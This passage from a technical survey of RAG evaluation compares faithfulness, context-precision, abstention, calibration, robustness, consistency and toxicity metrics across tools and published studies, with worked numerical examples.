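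Even if an answer is split perfectly into claims, some claims are hard to check. "German-born" supports "born in Germany" only if the checker accepts a small inference, and different models may differ on whether to accept it. A checker may also pass a claim that the context doesn't mention because it learned in training that the claim is true. That error would raise the faithfulness scores of pipelines that rely on memory, even though the metric is supposed to detect that reliance.

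Some claims need evidence from two documents. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) extends these metrics to images, audio and video, and is unrelated to the MIRAGE test set. Its adaptation of Ragas checks each claim against one retrieved document at a time, because the judge can't process all the documents together. If one document gives the amount that one company raised and another gives the amount that a second company raised, neither alone supports the claim that the first company raised more, so the checker would reject that claim even if it were correct.

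Even a reliable checker can't always identify whether the retriever or the generator caused an error. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) avoids this problem by scoring mainly answers that a model generated from an oracle context.

### One answer, several faithfulness scores

Tools that report "faithfulness" or "groundedness" give answer A different scores even if every judge works perfectly. The table assumes that each claim is one sentence, that the context doesn't mention the subject of the fifth claim, and that the retriever missed the current returns policy.

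| Tool | Unit | What counts as a pass | Answer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas | claim | the context supports it | 0.8 |
| RAGChecker | claim | a retrieved chunk supports it | 0.8 |
| TruLens | non-trivial sentence | graded from 0 to 3, then averaged | 0.8 |
| DeepEval (default) | claim | it doesn't contradict the context | 1.0 |
| Databricks | whole answer | it contains no hallucination | "no" |
| TREC support | sentence | the first cited document supports it | depends on the citations |

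Tools differ most in how they treat claims that the context doesn't mention. DeepEval's *Faithfulness* metric counts a claim as truthful if it "does not contradict any facts presented in the retrieval_context". Answer A's invented fifth claim passes this test, so A gets a perfect score. An optional setting, off by default, stops ambiguous claims from counting as faithful.

DeepEval isn't consistent about this rule. The FAQ on the same page says that a true claim counts as unfaithful if the retrieved text doesn't contain it. Confident AI, the company that makes DeepEval, also describes the metric as the share of claims that the context supports. Readers need to know the settings and the prompt to be sure which rule produced a published DeepEval score.

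The contradiction rule can be the stricter one for some claims. Suppose the retriever had returned both the outdated policy and the current one. Ragas would probably still pass the fourth claim, since the outdated policy supports it, and fail the fifth. DeepEval would fail the fourth claim, since the current policy contradicts it, and pass the fifth. Both would report 0.8, but each would fail a different claim.

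DeepEval also has three modes of calculation. In the default mode, a language model extracts the claims and judges them. In the hybrid mode, the language model still extracts the claims, but a separate model called Jev judges them. In the third mode, Jev evaluates the whole answer on three questions, and the score is a weighted average of the results. The first question, whether the context supports every claim, has a weight of two. The other two, whether any claim contradicts the context and how much of the answer is grounded, each have a weight of one. If Jev gave ideal responses of 0, 1 and 0.8 for answer A, the score would be 0.45, so DeepEval could give answer A either 1.0 or 0.45 under the same metric name.

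TruLens gives partial credit, so its score depends on how an answer's claims are divided into sentences. If answer A's last two claims shared a sentence, a judge might give that sentence one point out of three. With full marks for the other three sentences, the average would be 0.83. A tool that passes or fails whole sentences would fail that sentence and give 0.75. TruLens also counts a statement that declines to answer as grounded, so a pipeline that often abstains can have high groundedness while providing little information.

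Databricks' RetrievalGroundedness judge gives one verdict for the whole answer, "yes" if it is grounded and "no" if it contains hallucinations, so longer answers are more likely to fail. If each claim independently had a 95 percent chance of being supported, an answer with one claim would pass 95 percent of the time and an answer with ten claims would pass about 60 percent of the time. The average share of supported claims would be 95 percent in both cases.

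### What "context precision" and "context utilization" mean

The names of the retrieval scores cause similar confusion. Ru and colleagues define context precision as the share of retrieved chunks that contain at least one claim from the reference answer. Galileo's *Context Precision* is also a plain percentage, but it counts the chunks that are relevant to the user's question.

Ragas' *Context Precision* depends on the order of the chunks as well. The formula is

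$$\text{Context precision} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{precision@}k \times v_k}{\text{number of relevant chunks in the top } K}$$

where $v_k$ is 1 if the chunk at rank $k$ is relevant and 0 otherwise. If a retriever returns five chunks and only the first is relevant, Ragas gives it 1.0, while the plain percentage is 0.2. If the relevant chunk comes last, both scores are 0.2. Ragas also has a version that matches document IDs and ignores the order, so the tool itself uses the name for two different calculations.

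The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* cites the Ragas documentation for context precision, but describes the metric as a model's ability to produce outputs that "correctly reflect and rely on the input context". That is close to a definition of faithfulness, which measures the answer, while context precision measures the retrieved chunks. A procurement officer who relied on the catalogue could require high context precision and get a system that retrieves well but whose answers aren't based on the retrieved chunks.

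"Context utilization" also has two meanings. In RAGChecker, it is the fraction of reference facts in the retrieved chunks that appear in the answer. If the chunks contained four of the six facts about returns, answer A would score 0.75 for using three of them. Ragas uses the name for its rank-weighted score when the judge compares each chunk with the pipeline's response instead of a reference. Under this measure, the outdated policy document counts as useful because answer A repeated its contents.

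### How well do the scores match human labels?

Many tools come with a published comparison to human labels, but few of those comparisons run several tools on the same answers. The most common shared test is WikiEval, which Es and colleagues built from 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022. ChatGPT wrote a question for each page and answered it twice, once with the page's introduction and once without it. Two annotators chose the more faithful answer. Ragas agreed with the annotators in 95 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent when ChatGPT scored each answer from 0 to 10.

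*RAG-Zeval* (2025) ran several tools on WikiEval with the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. It reports a best and a worst figure for agreement with the human choices. The figures probably differ because ties count as right in the best case and wrong in the worst.

| Method | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| ARES | 100.0% | 85.6% |
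| TruLens | 98.4% | 67.6% |
| Ragas | 96.0% | 88.4% |
| RAGChecker | 97.6% | 89.6% |

Ragas and RAGChecker, which split answers into claims, had a smaller gap between the two cases than ARES and TruLens, which in this test asked the model for an overall score. A smaller gap is useful for separating similar answers. *RAG-Zeval*'s own method did best, with 98.4 percent in the worst case. But ROUGE-L, which only compares words and their order, reached 90 percent without any language model, so WikiEval must be an easy test in which the less faithful answer usually looks different from the source. High agreement on it doesn't show that a tool can detect one changed date in a long answer.

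Ru and colleagues set a harder task using 280 pairs of answers from their eight pipelines. Two annotators rated which answer in each pair was better and by how much. The researchers calculated the correlation between these ratings and the difference between each tool's scores for the two answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. For the overall rating, RAGChecker reached 0.62 and the best Ragas metric 0.48. ROUGE-L reached 0.43, ahead of the best TruLens metric at 0.35 and the best ARES metric at 0.18. The two annotators' ratings correlated at 0.70 with each other, so no tool could be expected to do much better than that.

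The annotators rated correctness, completeness and overall quality, so these results don't show that TruLens or ARES measures faithfulness badly. The best metric from each of those two tools was answer relevance, which assesses whether an answer addresses the question. RAGChecker had access to the reference answer and was compared using the score that matched each human question. The test shows that a metric for one property is a poor substitute for a metric for another, and that RAGChecker is a reasonable choice for predicting overall preferences.

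*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) is one of two studies from that year that checked Ragas-style faithfulness on new answers. Two experts scored 50 answers from three question sets, and Ragas scored the same answers with GPT-5.1 as the judge. The experts' scores correlated at 0.96 with each other and at about 0.80 on average with the Ragas scores. The mean Ragas score was 0.76, slightly higher than the experts' means of 0.75 and 0.70. The formula is evidently clear enough for two people to apply it almost identically, so most of the remaining disagreement comes from the automated judge.

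*ragR* (2026) describes a version of the metrics for the programming language R and compares its labels with those of two annotators in three experiments. The tool and the annotators agreed on 90 to 93 percent of labels for faithfulness and 81 to 88 percent for context precision, where Cohen's kappa was 0.59 to 0.72.

The faithfulness figure is weak evidence of how well the tool catches unsupported claims. *ragR* also reports AC1, which corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but works better when one label is much more common than the other. In the experiment with the lowest raw agreement, 90.1 percent, AC1 was at least 0.885. If the labels were simply yes or no, those two numbers imply that at least 92 percent of the labels were the same, presumably "supported". A judge that marked every claim as supported would probably have agreed with the annotators about as often as the tool did.

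*Deepchecks* (2026) avoids that imbalance by using equal numbers of good and bad answers. It compares the company's own evaluator with Ragas and LangSmith, another commercial tool, on several human-labeled datasets. An answer counts as good only if it is both correct and faithful. Neither competitor gives a single verdict on both, so the company combined each tool's metrics in the way that gave that tool its highest score. This helps the competitors, but the company still designed the test around its own product's definition of a good answer.

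The TREC organizers have tested automation on a larger scale, with 93 runs from 20 groups in the full RAG task of 2024 (a run is one system's complete set of answers). *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) compares two methods on 21 topics. In one, a model drafted the nuggets, and NIST assessors edited them and checked the answers. In the other, models wrote the nuggets and checked the answers without human assessors. The two methods ranked the runs in a similar order, but they often disagreed on individual topics. Automatic nugget scores can therefore help rank systems over a whole test set, but they are weak evidence about any single answer.

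*The Great Nugget Recall* adds a control in which people create the nuggets and a model only assigns them. If its scores match the manual scores better than fully automatic scores do, the model's nugget lists are the weak point.

### Eight ways to change a sentence

In *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system*, Mehta, Ojo and Curry (2026) tested whether metrics detect when a change of wording changes the meaning. They took questions and answers from four public datasets and used a small Llama model to rewrite the answers in eight ways: negation, changed word forms, reordering, paraphrase, active or passive voice, direct or indirect speech, synonyms, and altered numbers. They selected 500 of the results and labelled by hand whether each one still matched the original.

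For each metric, they report the AUC, the probability that an answer with its meaning intact scores higher than one with a changed meaning. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Some of the results:

| Metric | Altered numbers | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.854 | 0.542 |
| Word overlap (token F1) | 0.111 | not given |
| BERTScore (precision) | not given | 0.381 |
| Language model judging meaning | not given | 0.695 |

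Word overlap failed on numbers because changing 100 to 101 leaves nearly all the words in place. BERTScore, which compares embeddings, did well overall but was worse than chance on negation because adding "not" barely changes the embedding. Faithfulness did best on numbers but was close to chance on negation, which is a serious weakness for any tool that checks medical or legal text. The 0.854 score on numbers needs some caution because changing a number almost always changes the meaning, so only a few answers in that group can have kept their original meaning.

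Context precision and context recall scored 0.5 on most of the eight changes, and Mehta and colleagues conclude that robust evaluations should exclude them. The result doesn't justify that conclusion, because both metrics compare the retrieved chunks with the reference answer, and the experiment changed only the generated answer. Their scores couldn't have changed, however well they measure retrieval.

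Their other recommendation, to combine metrics with different weaknesses, has better support. A language model that judged meaning had trouble with indirect speech, and a similarity score based on embeddings had trouble with numbers. A tester who used both and reported them separately would catch errors that one alone would miss.

### Is a faithful answer from a false source a success?

The fourth claim in answer A repeats an outdated policy. This claim raises the pipeline's faithfulness score and lowers its precision score, and researchers disagree about which effect is correct.

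The argument for counting the answer as a success is that the generator correctly used the document it was given. Es and colleagues want the retrieved context to justify the answer, which matters in fields such as law, where information changes constantly. TruLens' *The RAG Triad* describes an application that passes its checks as "hallucination free up to the limit of its knowledge base". On this view, the shop should fix the outdated document. Penalizing the generator would encourage builders to choose models that override documents with what they learned in training, and such a model might give an old policy even when the document contains last week's update.

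The argument against giving an answer credit for matching an incorrect context is that the customer loses the refund whether the context or the generator was at fault. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, warns that an answer can be faithful to an incorrect context, and the *Deepchecks* labels count such an answer as bad. Ru and colleagues go further and partly blame the generator. They measure its noise sensitivity, the share of its claims that a retrieved chunk supports but the reference doesn't. With chunks from the same retriever, E5-Mistral, the share was 32 percent for GPT-4 and 42 percent for Mixtral. Some of those claims were probably true details that the reference left out, but the gap suggests that generators differ in how well they choose what to repeat.

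Prompting a model to be more faithful can also make it more sensitive to noise. When Ru and colleagues added instructions to be faithful, use more of the context and ignore noise, faithfulness rose from 92.2 to 93.6 percent, but noise sensitivity also rose, from 35.4 to 38.1 percent.

TruLens also claims that answers are accurate if the database contains only accurate information. The Sunrise Holidays case is a counterexample, because the document was accurate but the reply was wrong. An accurate document about the wrong year or product can cause the same kind of error.

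Both sides have a point, because they judge different things. Faithfulness is a fair test of a generator that has no way to know a document is out of date. Someone choosing between two finished products should put correctness first, since users get the errors of the whole pipeline. A tester can serve both purposes by labelling each claim twice, once against the context and once against the reference, and publishing the share of claims in each of the four combinations. Ru and colleagues' results are enough to calculate these shares for their best pipeline, E5-Mistral with GPT-4, where "incorrect" includes true claims missing from the reference.

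| | Answer A | E5-Mistral with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and correct | 3 of 5 claims | 60.6% |
| Supported but incorrect | 1 of 5 | 32.4% |
| Unsupported but correct | 0 of 5 | 1.4% |
| Unsupported and incorrect | 1 of 5 | 5.7% |

Faithfulness is the sum of the first two rows, and precision is the sum of the first and third. A vendor who publishes only this pipeline's 93 percent faithfulness leaves out the second row, which contains most of the claims a user would need to check.

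## How should abstention, confidence and unstable answers be scored?

A pipeline can raise its faithfulness or claim precision simply by answering fewer questions. If it declines whenever a question looks hard, its remaining answers contain fewer mistakes, but more users leave with nothing. Abstention means declining for lack of evidence, while a safety refusal means declining because the request is harmful. (Some of the studies below call abstention "refusal".)

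*Coverage* is the share of questions that a pipeline answers, and *selective accuracy* is the share of those answers that are right. Overall accuracy is the share of all questions that the pipeline answers correctly, so an abstention lowers it as much as an error does.

| | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 72 | 54 |
| Wrong | 18 | 6 |
| Abstained | 10 | 40 |
| Coverage | 90% | 60% |
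| Overall accuracy | 72% | 54% |
| Selective accuracy | 80% | 90% |

A leads by 18 points on overall accuracy and B leads by 10 points on selective accuracy, so either vendor could truthfully advertise the higher "accuracy".

### What a wrong answer costs

One way to combine the two is to give one point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention and a penalty of $p$ points for a wrong answer. A then scores $72 - 18p$ and B scores $54 - 6p$. The scores are equal when

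$$72 - 18p = 54 - 6p, \quad \text{so} \quad 12p = 18 \quad \text{and} \quad p = 1.5.$$

A gives 18 more right answers than B but also 12 more wrong ones, so A scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the credit for a right one, and B scores higher if it is more.

The penalty also sets how sure a pipeline should be before it answers. If an answer has probability $c$ of being right, its expected score is $c - p(1-c)$, which is above zero when $c > p/(1+p)$. With no penalty, guessing never hurts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that this encourages models to bluff, and finds that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade answers only as right or wrong. It proposes stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 percent, but the formula gives 3.)

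Published penalties for wrong answers differ enough to change which system wins in the example. *CRAG* (2024), an early RAG benchmark from Meta, gives 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one, 0 for a missing one and −1 for an incorrect one, and calls the average "truthfulness". If all the right answers were perfect, A would win by 0.54 to 0.48. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) uses CRAG's 4,409 questions but reports only the share answered correctly, which would widen A's lead to 0.72 against 0.54. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) uses a penalty of 4, with which B would win by 0.30 to 0.

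Do Rosario and colleagues uploaded the same 1,000 documents to three commercial RAG products and asked each product 1,000 short factual questions three times.

| Product | Coverage | Overall accuracy | Selective accuracy | Score, p = 1 | Score, p = 4 | Score, p = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 96.7% | 94.8% | 98.0% | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| Gemini | 99.8% | 96.8% | 97.0% | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
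| CustomGPT.ai | 88.9% | 86.6% | 97.5% | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

The products are within a point of each other on selective accuracy, so most of the difference between them comes from how often they abstain. Gemini has the highest overall accuracy but falls to last place once the penalty passes about 5.6. CustomGPT.ai employs Do Rosario and colleagues, who disclose this and also that the other two products were told to decline when the documents lacked the answer, while CustomGPT.ai's product was not.

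OpenAI's first place at every penalty depends partly on 18 questions whose answers the documents didn't contain. The scoring rule counts any answer to these questions as wrong, even a true one, and Gemini gave 33 true answers to them over the three runs. Without that rule, Gemini would lead at a penalty of 1, by about 0.94 to 0.93, and OpenAI's lead at a penalty of 4 would shrink from 0.069 to about 0.024.

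A penalty score therefore means little unless the tester publishes the penalty with it. Publishing the numbers of right, wrong and abstained answers is better, because readers can then apply whatever penalty suits their use. The tester should also report whether the pipeline's instructions stated the penalty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends stating it, so that a model can adjust. Do Rosario and colleagues applied their penalty afterwards, to measure how the products behave as sold.

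### Confidence and the risk-coverage curve

If a pipeline attaches a confidence score to each answer, a tester can compare pipelines at equal coverage. The tester withholds answers step by step, starting with the least confident, and records the error rate among the rest. Plotting that error rate against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. To match B at 60 percent coverage, A would have to withhold 30 answers, at least 12 of them wrong. Withholding 30 at random would remove only about 6 wrong answers, so A's confidence scores would have to do twice as well as chance.

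Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether the stated confidence matches the actual accuracy. The tester groups the answers into bins by confidence and calculates

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are their accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a pipeline gives 60 answers with 95 percent confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 with 65 percent confidence, of which 18 are right. The gaps are 15 and 20 points, so the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.20 = 0.17$.

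A confidence score can have a low ECE and still be useless for deciding which answers to withhold. If the same pipeline gave every answer a confidence of 66 percent, equal to its overall accuracy, it would have a perfect ECE of zero, but the scores wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Testers therefore also report the AUC, which here is the probability that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one.

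Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, measured both for four small open models, each given three retrieved Wikipedia passages per question. Depending on the model and retriever, average ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.58 and AUC from 0.55 to 0.68. They separately tested two of the models with a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two others. When the other two passages supported a wrong answer, ECE rose by about a third, while the stated confidence hardly changed. When they were unrelated, the models became more confident.

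In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found much better calibration when a useful passage was present. They asked each question 16 times and used the agreement between the answers as the confidence. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. For a LLaMA model on English questions, the score was 0.127 without documents, 0.192 with ten irrelevant chunks, and 0.026 with one useful chunk among nine irrelevant ones.

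The teams may disagree partly because they obtained confidence in different ways. With the same mix of one useful and nine irrelevant chunks, one of the prompts Zhou and colleagues used to ask the model for its confidence had a Brier score of 0.208, eight times the score for agreement over 16 samples. Reports of calibration should therefore specify the method. Measuring agreement over 16 samples also takes far more computation than asking the model for its confidence.

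The wording of an answer is a poor substitute for either method. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of language models in general, 75 percent of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64 against 40 percent), but hedging predicted errors only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.56).

### Questions without an answer

All 100 questions in the worked example had answers. A system should abstain when a question has no answer, so a tester needs two error rates: the share of unanswerable questions the system answers, and the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests models without retrieval, reports abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. This measure is not sufficient alone, because a model that never answers would score 100 percent.

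The mix of questions also changes the penalty at which the ranking flips. Suppose the tester adds 50 unanswerable questions, and A answers 30 of them while B answers 10. A now scores $72 - 48p$ and B scores $54 - 16p$, so B takes the lead at a penalty of about 0.56 instead of 1.5. Under CRAG's penalty of 1, A wins on the original questions but loses on the larger set.

Researchers also disagree about which questions are unanswerable. Suppose the retriever returns only irrelevant passages, but the generator answers correctly from its training. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*, label a question as unanswerable if the retrieved documents support none of the reference claims, so they would count this answer as an error. It is also an error under do Rosario and colleagues' rule if the whole collection lacks the fact. Zhou and colleagues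 would instead count abstaining as the error, provided the model usually gets the question right in repeated trials. A law firm that wants every statement traceable to a file would side with Song and colleagues, while the operator of a general search assistant might not. Benchmark designers have to pick one rule and publish it, because the rules score the same behaviour differently.

Trust-Score, an early measure from Song and colleagues, is the average of three F1 scores, one each for abstaining on the right questions, correct claims and citations. The abstention score is itself the average of one F1 for abstentions and one for answers. A model that never answered would get an abstention score of 0.41 on one of their test sets, which has 295 answerable and 705 unanswerable questions, and 0.26 on another, which has 610 answerable and 338 unanswerable. The abstention score therefore isn't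 comparable between test sets with different proportions of unanswerable questions.

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tried to write unanswerable questions that neither the documents nor the model could answer. They froze a copy of the wiki for the video game Minecraft at 31 March 2025, and wrote 700 answerable questions from that copy and 300 unanswerable ones from pages created later. They also checked whether models could answer the 300 questions without documents. The table shows averages over 40 configurations of 27 models.

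| | No retrieval | One retrieval | Up to two further rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

The further rounds raised accuracy by less than a point and lowered abstention by ten points. In one case, a model abstained correctly after the first search, then found a passage about a similar creature and used it to answer. Adding query rewriting and a reranker also reduced correct abstention in all 12 models tested. A builder who tuned a pipeline only on answerable questions might adopt all these additions without noticing the drop in abstention.

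*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for retrieval itself. On 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, search raised answer accuracy from 55.5 to 68.8 percent but lowered correct abstention from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. The paper's headline figures, a 24 percent gain and a 12.8 percent drop, are relative changes. Correct abstention fell from 60.8 to 27.5 percent in one small model, Hermes3-3B, but by only about 2.5 points on average in the other eight.

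The two benchmarks use different kinds of unanswerable question. In DeclineCraft, the retrieved pages lack a needed fact, which can prompt a model to abstain. Xie and colleagues use questions about unknown future events, questions with false premises ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and underspecified questions such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", where a search can return a plausible answer to one reading. They also allowed up to ten searches, and extra searches hurt abstention in DeclineCraft too.

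Some responses deny a question's premise instead of answering or abstaining. One DeclineCraft question is how much protection copper horse armor gives, and the correct answer in the newer game is 4 points. One model replied that the item did not exist and would give 0. Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure because the model had no evidence for its denial. When they counted denials as abstentions, their findings about retrieval held, but those about reasoning modes and release dates changed.

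Training a model to abstain more can reduce wrong answers to unanswerable questions but increase refusals of answerable ones. Trust-Align 3B, a model tuned for abstention, abstained correctly on 89.3 percent of DeclineCraft's unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7 percent for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6 percent of the answerable ones. Not all of its abstentions on answerable questions were generator errors, because the retriever missed the relevant chunk for 9 percent of these questions.

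### When retrieval returns the wrong text

A pipeline is reliable under poor retrieval if its accuracy stays high when irrelevant, conflicting or outdated documents enter the context. The basic measure is accuracy with clean context minus accuracy with those documents added. Documents that an attacker planted are a security matter.

Counting how many wrong answers retrieval corrects and how many correct answers it makes wrong is also useful, because these changes can cancel out in overall accuracy. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) compared two small models with and without retrieval. For Gemma3-4B, retrieval corrected 156 answers and made 145 wrong. For MedGemma-4B, a medical version, it corrected 124 and made 148 wrong. Neither net change was statistically significant, even though retrieval changed the result on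 about 300 questions for Gemma3-4B and 270 for MedGemma-4B.

Noise tests aren't standardized, so the same percentage of noise can mean different things. *ReFilter* (2026) randomly replaces 33 or 66 percent of the retrieved content with irrelevant medical text, which may remove the answer. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) instead adds up to eight irrelevant passages to five relevant ones, so all the useful text remains even at 62 percent noise.

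Replacing chunks therefore mixes the effects of distraction and missing evidence. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also replaces chunks at random. When the noise rose from 10 to 30 percent, the average F1 fell 19 percent, from 0.548 to 0.442, and the hit rate fell 21 percent, from 0.711 to 0.561. The missing evidence could account for the whole loss in F1.

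Random text is also easier to ignore than text that looks right. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) reports that its method degrades "only marginally" with about 70 percent random documents. That result is little evidence of how the method would handle plausible but outdated text, such as last year's price list. RGB, an older benchmark described in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026), had separate tests for irrelevant text, contradictory text, missing answers and combining documents.

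*RARE* (Zeng and Cao, 2025) tests more realistic faults. It uses 48,322 questions built from 400 time-sensitive documents on finance, economics and policy, and alters the questions, the documents and the retrieval results separately. Pipelines were least robust to altered documents, regardless of generator size.

Testers also need to decide which answer is right when documents conflict. Liu and colleagues argue that a model can't tell which document is true, so it should ignore them all and answer from its training. That rule is reasonable for encyclopedia questions, but it would be a bad one for a shop whose new returns policy contradicts the old one, since the model may not have seen either policy in training. A test for outdated documents could avoid this problem by dating each version and instructing the pipeline to use the latest.

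### Repeated runs and reworded questions

A pipeline can also give different answers to the same question with the same documents. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied an agentic pipeline at Adobe, in which the model decides what to search for and how often. They ran each of 739 questions about product documentation ten times. The pipeline retrieved the reference page in 61.5 percent of runs. It found the page at least once for 69.4 percent of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9 percent.

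About a quarter of the pairs of runs gave answers that differed in substance. For each of these pairs, Gupta and colleagues identified the first step where the runs diverged. That step was retrieval in 44 percent of these pairs, often because one run issued more parallel searches than the other, and generation in 18 percent. In 185 pairs, the two runs had the same retrieval steps but made directly contradictory claims.

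Pipelines that make fewer decisions seem more consistent. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) tested three types of pipeline on 20 questions, asking each question three times at temperature 0, which should minimize randomness. Ordinary retrieval by embeddings got the same label all three times on every question. Labels changed on seven of the 20 questions for a pipeline in which the model writes database queries, and on two for one based on a knowledge graph. Results from the commercial products in Do Rosario and colleagues' test changed between repeats on roughly 1 to 3 percent of questions. In the medical multiple-choice study, agreement between runs was at least 99 percent, though choosing from a fixed list leaves less room for answers to vary.

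*Beyond Similarity Search* credits a question only if all three attempts pass. This is a sensible standard for a deployed product, but it becomes stricter with every extra run. If a pipeline has a 90 percent chance of answering each question correctly, independently each time, it will get 73 percent of questions right every time over three runs, but only 35 percent over ten. Reports that use this standard should therefore include the number of runs and the average score per run.

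Rewording a question tests whether the pipeline responds to the question's meaning rather than its wording. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) measures consistency at three levels. The end-to-end test retrieves documents separately for each version of the question and compares the answers. The generator test compares the answers when the same documents are supplied with every version. The retriever test measures intersection over union, which is the number of documents retrieved for both of two versions divided by the number of distinct documents retrieved for either. If five documents are retrieved for each version and three are shared, the overlap is 3/7, or 43 percent. Low overlap does no harm if the documents that differ also contain the answer, so the retriever score is useful mainly for explaining a poor end-to-end result.

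A pipeline that gives the same wrong answer every time, or always abstains, is consistent but not reliable. Testers can avoid rewarding this kind of consistency by reporting the share of questions that the pipeline gets right every time, sometimes and never. For unanswerable questions, abstaining counts as right. Repeating these questions matters too because, as *Beyond Similarity Search* points out, a pipeline may abstain on one attempt and make a false statement on the next.

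## How is harmful output measured once documents are in the prompt?

A pipeline can give correct, cited and consistent answers and still help someone commit fraud. Testers have three common ways to measure harmful output. A *toxicity score* rates how rude or hateful the wording is. A *hazard label* records whether a response helps with any harm on a stated list, and the unsafe-response rate is the share of responses that do. A *refusal rate* is the share of requests the system declines.

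These measures can give conflicting results for the same answer. Retrieval adds to the problem because some of the answer's words come from the retrieved documents.

### One archive, four answers

Suppose a newspaper builds a pipeline on its own archive. The exchanges in the table are invented.

| Exchange | Toxicity score | Hazard label | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student asks how a 1930s editorial described immigrants. The pipeline quotes it, slurs included, and explains the context. | high | safe | no |
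| A user asks for help with a scam. The pipeline politely explains how to run it. | low | unsafe | no |
| A user makes the same request. The pipeline replies that the archive has nothing on the subject. | low | safe | yes |
| A student asks when armies first used poison gas. The pipeline declines on safety grounds. | low | safe | yes |

The toxicity score flags only the first answer, which is good, and not the second, which is the only harmful one. The refusal rate counts the third and fourth answers the same way, although the third is an abstention and the fourth is a safety refusal of a harmless question. In the third case, the pipeline might have explained the scam if the retriever had found an article about it.

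Hazard labels work best here, but they depend on the list of hazards and on whoever applies it. A labeler using a stricter list could mark the quoted slurs as unsafe.

### Which toxicity classifiers can testers still use?

For years the usual toxicity score came from Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It scores a text from 0 to 1 for how likely the text is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

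Perspective scores a text without its context, so a slur gets the same score whether the writer endorses it or quotes it to condemn it. Studies reviewed by Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective labelled replies to hate speech as hateful. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. A pipeline for a gay men's health charity could therefore receive high toxicity scores even if none of its answers were rude.

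Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, so a pipeline that quotes an offensive source after a long summary would appear less toxic than one that quotes it immediately.

Old and new scores aren't comparable either, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving each version a number. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to nontoxic and 232 changed the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49 percent, and the ranking of the 37 language models in HELM, a large benchmark suite, also changed.

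Perspective will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February and won't help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. These help with checking old results, but they can't be used to score a new pipeline's answers.

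The main alternatives have problems of their own:

- Detoxify is open source, but its developers trained it on Jigsaw's data, so it shares Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and its documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic whatever the author's intent.
- OpenAI's moderation service is free and has 13 fixed categories. Users call it by a name that always points to the latest model, so the model can change between two tests.
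- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, from Meta and Google, have downloadable weights that a tester can keep fixed. The tester writes the definition of harm into the prompt, so two testers with the same model can still measure different things.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both a fixed version and a clear statement of what it measures. They recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers. Scoring quotations separately from the generator's own words would also help when evaluating a pipeline, since a high score on the quotations alone reflects the collection more than the generator.

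### The AILuminate hazard list

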